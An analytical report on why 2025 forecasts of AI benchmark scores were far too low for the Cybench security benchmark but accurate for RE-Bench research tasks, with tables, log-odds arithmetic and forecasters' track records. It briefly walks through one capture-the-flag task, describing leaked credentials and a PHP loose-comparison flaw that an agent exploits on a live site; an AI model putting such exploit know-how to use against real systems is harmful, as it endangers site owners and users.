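# Why forecasts of AI performance are more accurate for some tasks than others: cybersecurity benchmarks and machine-learning research tasks compared

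## The two benchmarks and how a forecast about them is scored

People often forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by predicting a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. In a survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 20 percentage points too low on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks and almost exactly right on one of machine-learning research tasks.

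Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) gathered these forecasts for *AI 2025 Forecasts* between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, later worked with the survey's organisers to compare the forecasts with the results. The security benchmark is Cybench and the research benchmark is RE-Bench. Comparing results across the two needs some care because a point on one scale does not correspond to a point on the other, and the survey's rules treated repeated attempts differently on each.

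### Cybench

Cybench contains 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of security specialists attack deliberately vulnerable programs. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind each vulnerability, and a team shows that it has exploited the vulnerability by submitting the flag. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four professional-level competitions (HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert). They used only contests from 2022 to 2024 because a model may have been trained on published solutions to older ones. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous problems.

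In MOTP, one of the HKCert tasks, the target is a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The AI system receives a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The file login.php contains the username and password, and google2fa.php checks the one-time codes with PHP's loose comparison, which accepts a plain "true" in place of a code. To get the real flag, the system has to notice both flaws and send a request that exploits them together to a live copy of the site.

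The AI system works as an agent on a Linux machine. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next command until it submits an answer or runs out of turns (15 in the main tests by Zhang and colleagues). A correct flag earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The Cybench score is the percentage of tasks solved. With 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a forecast that misses by 20 points is off by eight tasks.

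A system can also attempt the tasks with guidance. Zhang and colleagues split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the credentials, and asked the system these in order. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, solved 12.5% of the tasks unguided and 17.5% with guidance. The Cybench website lists guided and unguided results separately, and the survey used the unguided ones.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the 2024 tests, the best of eight models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

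First-solve times understate how long an ordinary specialist would need, because each is the fastest team's time in a competition. The human score of 100% means that at least one team solved each task, not that any one team solved all 40. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution script for every task, so a perfect score is possible.

### RE-Bench

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, built RE-Bench to measure how far AI can automate AI research. Its seven problems are open-ended, with no flag to find and no point at which the task is complete. The agent starts from working code and improves it as much as it can within the time limit. In one problem, it speeds up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In another, it fine-tunes GPT-2, training this early language model further for a particular purpose. Binksmith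 and colleagues count two problems scored on running time, three on loss (the size of a model's errors) and two on win rate.

Running times, losses and win rates do not average sensibly, so METR converts each result to a common scale:

normalized score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The starting score is the score of the code the agent receives, and the reference score is the score of a human expert's solution. As a made-up example, suppose the starting code wins 20% of comparisons on a win-rate problem and the reference solution wins 60%. An agent whose code wins 50% scores (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. An agent can score above 1 by beating the reference solution. Code that wins 70% scores 1.25, and a perfect win rate would score 2.0. The formula also works for running time and loss, where lower is better, because both differences are then negative and the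 signs cancel.

The RE-Bench score is the average over the seven problems. A system can average above 1 by doing very well on problems where scores can go far above the reference solution's, even if it falls short of the reference solution on several others.

METR gave the same problems to skilled machine-learning engineers, some with more than five years of highly relevant experience. The median score rose from 0.05 with two hours to 0.66 with eight, so a score of 1 is well above what the median engineer achieves in a working day. The 90th-percentile score rose from 0.20 to 1.22. The best score from eight eight-hour runs averaged 1.27.

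Nobody has established the highest attainable score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, averaged METR's estimates of the best achievable result on each problem to get 1.67. Epoch AI averaged the maxima in the survey's background material, which range from 1.25 to 2.53 depending on the problem, to get 1.82. Binksmith and colleagues themselves estimated the maximum at about 2.0 with no time limit, and at 1.5 to 1.8 for people with a week.

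Epoch AI treats its figure of 1.82 as a theoretical maximum. That seems too strong, because Binksmith and colleagues presented their ceiling for each problem as an estimate of what a week of human work could achieve. A system that works for longer, or finds a method no engineer considered, could exceed those ceilings. Any statement about how close a system has come to the maximum score on RE-Bench therefore depends on a judgement about what that maximum is, which Cybench does not require.

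### What a forecast question has to fix

A benchmark becomes a forecasting question once someone writes down which result will count. Forecasters call that result, together with the rules for choosing it, the resolution. The survey's rules also appear in two matching questions on the prediction-market site Manifold, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* and *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* RE-Bench tasks.

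Both questions have a deadline of 31 December 2025 and take their result from AI Digest, the publication that ran the survey. Both cover only the original tasks. Cybench's makers planned to add new ones, so Binksmith and colleagues tied that question to the 40 tasks of August 2024. Any AI system is eligible if it has no systematic unfair advantage over the human comparison group, such as internet access that the humans lacked. Its computing must not cost more than paying a person to do the same task equally well. If a model saw the answers in training and this substantially raised its score, AI Digest can adjust or discard the score.

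Even detailed rules leave room for judgement. For example, Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench result came from five of the seven problems. Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored about 25% in internal tests on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%.

A larger source of variation is elicitation, the effort that testers put into tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget to get the best performance from a model. Much of this effort goes into the scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and feeds back the output. Pimpale and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, with their own simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A forecaster who predicts the best score must therefore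 predict both how good the models will be and how much effort testers will put into elicitation.

The number of attempts is the part of elicitation that is easiest to write into a rule. A single-attempt score counts the tasks that a system solves on its first and only try. A best-of-k score (testers write "pass@k") counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If a system solves a given task on a share q of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

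1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 10% and ten tries, this comes to 65%. The formula applies to a single task, not to a benchmark average. A system that averages 10% on Cybench might solve four tasks every time and the other 36 never, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score. Zhang and colleagues found that three attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score from 12.5% to 17.5% but left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 17.5%.

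On Cybench, the survey's rules accept the best of up to ten attempts. According to the organisers' reasoning, as reproduced on Manifold, human teams can usually submit more than one answer, though often with waiting periods or penalties. The organisers admit that ten is a judgement call. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports Cybench results for one, ten and thirty attempts, of which only the first two would qualify. With ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic managed to run.

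For RE-Bench, the rules on Manifold accept best-of-k scores and set no maximum for k. Human engineers can see their loss or running time as they work and keep their best version, so a machine that does the same gains no unfair advantage. The cost rule limits the number of attempts. At the end of 2024, the best AI result was 0.61, from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that made 128 half-hour attempts at each problem. That is 64 hours of machine time per problem, yet Binksmith and colleagues estimated the cost at $1,300, compared with $1,500 for the median engineer's eight hours. For SWE-bench Verified, they accept only single attempts, because a working programmer cannot see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct.

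A forecaster also needs a baseline score, which is the best AI result known at the time. If the baseline and the score that resolves the forecast are measured under different conditions, performance can appear to jump when the models haven't changed, or a real jump can be hidden.

### Errors, intervals and the S-shaped curve

Each respondent gave a central estimate. The median forecast is the middle value when these estimates are sorted, and a few extreme answers barely change it. The signed error is the forecast minus the result, so a negative value means the forecast was too low. For Cybench it was 62 − 82 = −20 points, and for RE-Bench it was 1.1 − 1.13 = −0.03. To compare the two errors, one can divide the RE-Bench error by the ceiling, which gives less than 2% of the scale for any of the three ceilings.

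A central estimate does not show how sure the forecaster was, so respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over many unrelated questions, about 80% of a careful forecaster's intervals should contain the outcome. The share of respondents whose intervals contained the result on a single question is harder to interpret, because they had read the same background material and one surprise can make most of them wrong. The width of an interval also matters, since a range from 10% to 100% on Cybench would almost certainly contain the result but would not be very informative.

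Errors in points have a further weakness, which comes from the way benchmark scores tend to rise. While only the easiest tasks are within a system's reach, the score is low and moves slowly. It climbs quickly as ability passes through the bulk of the tasks, and flattens when only the hardest remain. Pimpale and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that the path has a particular S shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

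Here p is the score divided by the ceiling, x is the release date or some measure of general ability, and a and b are constants that they fit to past results. They set the ceiling at 1 (that is, 100%) for Cybench and at 1.67 for RE-Bench. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ax + b

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, so steady growth in x produces equal steps in the log-odds. The S-shape is an assumption, and a benchmark with a cluster of very easy or very hard tasks could depart from it, but it lets forecasters compare progress at different heights of the curve.

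| Cybench score | Tasks solved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 32 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 36 | 2.20 |
| 97.5% | 39 | 3.66 |

Rising from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units of log-odds, while rising from 80% to 90% takes 0.81, about twice as much, though both add four solved tasks. The second rise takes more because it removes half of the system's failures, from eight unsolved tasks to four, while the first removes a fifth, from 20 to 16. The slope of the curve is a × p × (1 − p), which is 0.25a at 50% and 0.09a at 90%, so a small gain in ability adds nearly three times as many points at 50% as at 90%. A ten-point miss near the top of the scale therefore reflects a much larger error in estimating ability than a ten-point miss around the middle.

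At a score of 100%, the log-odds are infinite and the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. Cybench has reached that stage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved every task in a 35-task subset in single attempts, according to *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's published test results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a 97% success rate for Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench, but that figure comes from a pass-or-fail version of METR's data and has no direct equivalent on the normalized scale.

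For RE-Bench, p needs a looser reading. It is not a share of tasks solved, only a position between the starting code and an estimated maximum, and it moves with the estimate. The human results show by how much:

| Ceiling | Log-odds of the median engineer (0.66) | Log-odds at the 90th percentile (1.22) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | −0.43 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 1.82 | −0.56 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 2.0 | −0.71 | 0.45 | 1.16 |

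The two engineers' scores are the same in every row, but the distance between them in log-odds is nearly a quarter larger with the lowest ceiling than with the highest. Any log-odds comparison of the speed of AI progress on RE-Bench and Cybench is therefore uncertain by at least that much because of the choice of ceiling alone.

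## The 2025 survey compared with the results

Anyone could answer the AI Digest survey, so its respondents were people who had heard of it and cared enough about AI progress to take part. Binksmith and colleagues promoted it on Twitter, on their mailing list and through their own networks between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, and the organisers think their followers may have joined in. Shortly before the deadline, Jonas_, in *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where risks from AI are a frequent topic, to respond and to encourage any AI public intellectuals they knew to do the same. After filtering the data, the organisers had 421 respondents. Every question was optional, and 380 people gave a forecast for RE-Bench and 345 for Cybench.

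Most respondents were early in their careers. According to Epoch AI's figures, 27% reported no professional or academic experience in AI, about 58% reported five years or less, and about 15% reported more. Half of respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The organisers defined it as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

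The group's median forecast was too high on only one of the survey's five benchmarks. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014 for those with shorter timelines and +0.059 for the rest, on a scale where higher is better and the leaderboard runs from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good forecasters, a gap at least this large would occur 39% of the time.

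### Forecasts and outcomes on five benchmarks

The organisers chose five benchmarks that relate to the automation of AI research, some more directly than others. For each, the table shows the baseline score respondents saw, the median forecast and the result.

| Benchmark | Baseline score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
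| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, set two of these results. It solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic managed to set up, or 82%, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. With the missing task included, its score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the omission makes little difference. The same model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The RE-Bench result is from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems.

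OSWorld consists of simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first recorded the best AI system's result at the end of the year as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The corrected result is about level with that of computer-science students, who completed 72.4% of the tasks. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live data from the web. The OSWorld miss is therefore weaker evidence about forecasters than the Cybench miss, since Cybench's 40 tasks stayed the same all year.

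The median forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a review of an earlier set of forecasts, calls progress on that benchmark surprisingly slow.

Cybench was the worst miss among the benchmarks, but the revenue forecast was further off. The organisers asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Here too the starting figure was out of date, because the $4.7 billion in the background material relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure at the end of that year near $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's figure, so even a forecast of tripling from there, to $19.2 billion, would have been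 far too low.

The 80% intervals give a milder picture of the Cybench error. Fewer than half of the forecasters supplied one.

| Benchmark | Forecasters | Usable 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |

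Cybench had the lowest share of intervals containing the result of the five, but 91 of the 130 intervals (70%) still contained 82%, so most people who gave intervals had not ruled out the result. The median forecast was 62%, which was eight tasks too low. If the people who gave intervals had roughly the same central estimates as everyone else, half of them made a best guess of 62% or lower, and at least a fifth must have done so while giving a range that included 82%. On the revenue question, only 57.7% of intervals contained the result.

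Across all five benchmarks combined, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%, although the OSWorld share may predate the correction to that benchmark's result.

Small groups answered the same questions in the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a forecasting site. When three people had answered each question, the forecasts were 62.3% for Cybench and 1.01 for RE-Bench. With eight forecasters, the Cybench median was 70.3% and the upper quartile was 80.0%, just under the eventual result. The Cybench forecast later reached 82.6% with nine forecasters, but the question stayed open until the last day of 2025, so they may already have seen most of the year's scores. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.933 with 16 forecasters.

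Before the RE-Bench question closed, traders on Manifold gave a 40% chance to a score below 1.0, 19% to the range from 1.0 to 1.2, where the result fell, and 40% to anything higher. Interpolating within the middle range gives a median of about 1.10, the same as the survey's. This suggests that the survey's medians were not peculiar to its respondents, although the groups are tiny and some of their members may also have taken the survey.

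### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it, so two-thirds of the ranked respondents knew about o3 when they answered.

The o3 announcement changed the FrontierMath forecasts most. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% already exceeded the earlier median. The medians were therefore roughly 11% before the announcement and 51% after it, against a result of 40.7%. The overall median of 40% was close to the result only because it combined a group of forecasts that were far too low with a larger group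 that were somewhat too high. If the survey had closed a month earlier, the FrontierMath forecast would have been further off than the Cybench forecast.

The same caution applies to RE-Bench, though less strongly. Binksmith and colleagues say forecasts made after o3 were generally more bullish. A combined group's median can't be higher or lower than the medians of both its parts, so if the later group's median was above the combined 1.1, the earlier group's was 1.1 or lower. The near-exact match with 1.13 may therefore be partly due to when people happened to answer.

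Respondents had no o3 score on either benchmark. The RE-Bench baseline rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 during the survey, and the higher score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. No o3 result on Cybench had been published by May 2025. OpenAI had results that respondents did not have, from its own set of professional capture-the-flag tasks, on which o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 58%, a rise of about 1.5 in log-odds. These results aren't directly comparable with Cybench because the tasks differ, but they were a sign of how fast security scores were rising.

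OpenAI's announcement of o3 may have made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified worse. The announced score of 71.7% was the best of five attempts, so it did not qualify under the survey's rules. The best qualifying score in December 2024 was 62%. Anyone who started from 71.7% was nearly ten points too high, which may be one reason for the high median. Epoch AI also found that some respondents reasoned from the older figure of 55%, which would have lowered their forecasts.

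### Cybench and RE-Bench on one scale

Dividing each RE-Bench score by a ceiling of 1.82 puts both benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100%. The survey's organisers did not report these converted scores, which are simple arithmetic on the published ones. RE-Bench started at 34%, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 62%. For Cybench, the figures were 35%, 62% and 82%. The two benchmarks happened to have almost the same starting scores and median forecasts.

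Because the starting points are so close, the comparison barely depends on the shape of the curve between them. Log-odds are still useful for the size of the miss. The expected gain on Cybench is the log-odds of the forecast minus the log-odds of the baseline:

ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) = 0.49 − (−0.62) = 1.11

For RE-Bench, the failure share is the distance left to the ceiling, so the expected gain is

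ln(1.10 / 0.72) − ln(0.61 / 1.21) = 0.42 − (−0.68) = 1.11

Replacing the forecasts with the results in this calculation gives the actual gains. The table repeats the calculation with the other two estimates of the RE-Bench ceiling, 1.67 and 2.0.

| Benchmark and ceiling | Expected gain | Actual gain | Actual minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 100% | 1.11 | 2.14 | 1.03 |
| RE-Bench, 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.08 |
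| RE-Bench, 1.82 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| RE-Bench, 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.06 |

The median respondent expected the ratio of successes to failures to roughly triple on both benchmarks, a gain of about 1.11 in log-odds. On RE-Bench the ratio rose slightly more than expected. On Cybench it rose more than eightfold, from about one task solved for every two failed to about nine for every two.

Respondents expected roughly equal progress on the two benchmarks. They did not think that security tasks would prove harder for AI than research tasks, or that progress on them would be slower. The actual gain on Cybench was between 1.65 and 2 times the gain on RE-Bench, depending on the ceiling assumed for RE-Bench. Applying one general rate of progress to every benchmark would have produced the same pair of forecasts, but this doesn't establish that respondents reasoned that way. The expected gains match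 to two decimal places with a ceiling of 1.82, which is partly an accident of round numbers, and with a ceiling of 1.67 respondents expected slightly more progress on RE-Bench.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a model would reach at least "medium" for cybersecurity and a 65% chance for model autonomy, a category that includes a model's ability to improve itself. Both happened. The similar probabilities are only weak evidence that respondents expected similar progress in the two fields, because the thresholds may not be equally demanding.

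Changing a baseline shifts the expected and actual gains by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the last column. The Cybench baseline of 35% was already out of date when respondents saw it, but correcting it would shrink both gains and leave the miss at 1.03.

The finding also holds if a different model is counted. Without Claude Opus 4.5, the result could have been the 76.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of 1.80, which is still well above the expected 1.11. The RE-Bench result is less certain. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. To match the Cybench gain, one of them would have needed a score of about 1.39 if the ceiling is 1.67, 1.47 if it is 1.82, or 1.58 if it is 2.0. A somewhat higher score would therefore have narrowed the difference between the benchmarks, but removing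 it would have required a very large improvement on 1.13.

This does not show that forecasters are generally worse at predicting security scores. Each benchmark produced only one outcome, no matter how many people took part, and a single early or late model release could change it. Cybench and RE-Bench also differ in scoring as well as subject, and the two results came from different companies' models.

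The other three benchmarks further weaken the case for subject matter as the explanation. Measured in log-odds with a ceiling of 100%, the median forecast was 0.57 too low on OSWorld, 0.55 too high on SWE-bench Verified and 0.03 too low on FrontierMath. OSWorld doesn't test security, yet its score also exceeded the forecast. SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench both require a model to write code, but of the two, respondents overestimated the score only on SWE-bench Verified. More years of data would help, and AI Futures Project and AI Digest have repeated the survey for 2026.

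### Why respondents forecast high or low

Respondents could add a written reason for each forecast. Epoch AI read these after the results were known, which makes it easy to give too much weight to reasons that turned out to be wrong. Only a few dozen of the 345 people who made a Cybench forecast explained it, and they may not be typical of the whole group.

People who forecast 1.2 or more on RE-Bench tended to argue that companies would optimise heavily for such tasks. They also thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would do well on them, and that fast feedback on each change would help. People who forecast below 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called the number a naive guess. Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement but reached different forecasts. It is not always clear which past scores they used.

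The middle group's forecasts came closest to the result. This is modest evidence in favour of extrapolation, because the group was defined as those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result fell within that range.

Some RE-Bench forecasts were higher than the ceiling of 1.82. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered the ceiling, rather than considered it and disagreed. A score of 1.9 was technically possible, since the organisers' estimate with no time limit was slightly higher, but a system would have had to come close to the best imaginable result on all seven problems within a year.

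Respondents who gave high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified made similar arguments. They expected reasoning models to suit coding tasks and noted that companies work to raise this score. Anthropic, for instance, often lists it first when announcing a model. Some added that once a benchmark is in the steep part of its S-shaped curve, scores tend to approach the maximum quickly, so they forecast scores near 90%. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly sound and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80%. Faulty problems are an unlikely explanation, since they probably make up 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and the many models Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems.

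So the forecasts that accompanied arguments for fast progress through optimisation and reasoning models were too high on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The arguments may still be correct about the direction, but they give little indication of the amount, since a respondent could use the same reasons to justify a forecast of 1.2 or 1.6.

Respondents disagreed about what OSWorld's tasks required. Those with high forecasts saw engineering problems that companies could solve by spending more staff time on them. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required a model to interpret images of the screen, which language models did poorly. Their low forecasts came from misunderstanding the benchmark, since a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical display. Few people knew this when they made their forecasts.

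Something similar may have happened with Cybench. One of the two reasons Epoch AI gives for the low forecasts is that respondents pointed to the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. It is unclear how they turned that difficulty into a number. The background material showed two sample tasks, one that the fastest human team solved in 5 minutes and one that took nearly 25 hours. The longer task would make most people cautious, but a system could fail it and six others and still score 82%.

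Extending the trend in past scores would not necessarily have made the survey's forecast accurate. Pimpale and colleagues fitted such a trend, and their higher forecast for January 2026 was 66%, only four points above the survey's median. Neglect of past data can therefore explain some of the low individual forecasts, but it probably does not explain the whole 20-point miss.

Epoch AI's other reason is that many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing a high Cybench score, because it would look like evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks and would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Anthropic did publish, and its result decided the question. Someone who expected models to solve 80% of the tasks, but doubted that a company would publish such a score, had good reason to answer with a lower number. The median of 62% is thus partly a forecast of what companies would disclose, and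 respondents may have expected models to become better at security tasks than that number suggests.

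## Individual forecasters and expert panels

The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but some of its best-known respondents expected faster progress than occurred. Expert panels with a broader membership have mostly underestimated progress in AI.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasters

AI Futures Project, the research group that helped run the survey, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent over the course of 2027. Three of its staff shared their survey forecasts under their own names. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Staff could choose to stay anonymous, so these three may have done better than the staff as a whole. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous because he chose the scoring method and was in charge of resolving the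 questions.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Vollmer did particularly well on Cybench relative to other respondents, so they probably forecast higher scores than the median. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, and Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified. In each case they had expected faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo answered before OpenAI announced o3, so overreaction to it can't explain his error.

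Lifland compared his forecasts with the best scores a few weeks before the end of 2025. The Cybench score was higher than he had predicted, the OSWorld score was about as predicted, and the scores on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were lower than predicted. His largest error was on RE-Bench.

Anyone who expected somewhat faster progress on every benchmark would produce much of this pattern. The table illustrates this by raising each of the survey's median forecasts by 0.5 in log-odds, with a ceiling of 1.82 for RE-Bench.

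| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast raised by 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |

This imaginary forecaster's predictions are too low on Cybench, about right on OSWorld and too high on the other three, as Lifland's were. General optimism improves a forecast where the median was far too low and worsens it where the median was already right or too high. A forecaster can therefore seem good at predicting security results and bad at predicting research results without holding any special view about either.

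Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland all did worst on RE-Bench, and they seem to have expected especially fast progress on research tasks. General optimism does not explain their results, because the imaginary forecaster misses by about 12 points on FrontierMath and 11 on SWE-bench Verified, but by less than 10% of the scale on RE-Bench. Vollmer's record does fit that pattern. The comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo's and Larsen's results are relative to other respondents and Lifland did not say how he measured his errors. Still, expecting especially fast progress on research tasks would match *AI 2027*, in which the leading company concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The three men wrote that scenario together, so their errors are closer to one observation than to three.

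### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The paper favors the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result.

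Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than forecast. The prediction was a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The starting figure was probably o3's best-of-five score, in which case the baseline was too high and the real gain was larger.

AI Futures Project (2026) also found that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, was behind its forecast. This is mainly because the group lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. It now thinks uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year. The evidence is thin and inconsistent. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff reported a twofold speed-up in coding. In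 a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project concedes that the grade is arguably too harsh because uplift is hard to measure.

Their forecast of OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion against roughly $20 billion. For coding time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human), their accuracy depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they originally published, which contained an error.

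The scenario covers security only descriptively. The fictional company's model becomes a good hacker because its training in coding and web browsing also teaches it to hack. Looking back, the authors judge that real systems are very strong at assisting human hackers, but they are unsure how well the systems hack alone. They say AI has helped a good deal with coding and less with the rest of AI research. The grading therefore supports the idea that this group was too optimistic about research, but it includes no security score for comparison.

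### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She later found that she had overestimated progress on "pretty much every benchmark" except FrontierMath, where o3 sharply raised the best score. There may have been other exceptions, so it is unclear whether her Cybench forecast was above 82%.

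Cotra outranked nearly everyone even though she was too optimistic about most benchmarks. Like most respondents, she also greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion. She first blamed this on misreading the question as asking for revenue over the whole year. She then realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, in which case the misreading made no difference.

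Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025, then underestimated progress on software tasks in 2026. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest on record at the time was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In March she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) how she had reached the 24-hour forecast and why she no longer believed it.

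She had extended a trend in which horizons double at a steady rate. Starting from five hours, the horizon a year later is

5 × 2^(12/d) hours

where d is the doubling time in months. The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which gives about 16 hours. Cotra rounded this to two doublings a year, which gives 20, and added a little because recent progress had been faster. The doubling time since 2024 was 118 days, which would have given about 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that she should have relied on the previous year instead of the previous seven.

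By the time Cotra wrote this, METR, where she now works, had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the end-of-year horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it, and she reasoned that agents were unlikely to keep failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She was judging her own forecast by where the trend was heading, before any measured horizon had passed 24 hours.

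She still considered the forecast too conservative in August, when Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her review of ten other predictions, two each about playing games, organising events, making videos, designing games and mathematics. In each field, she had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do an easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for a harder one. She now thinks AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted.

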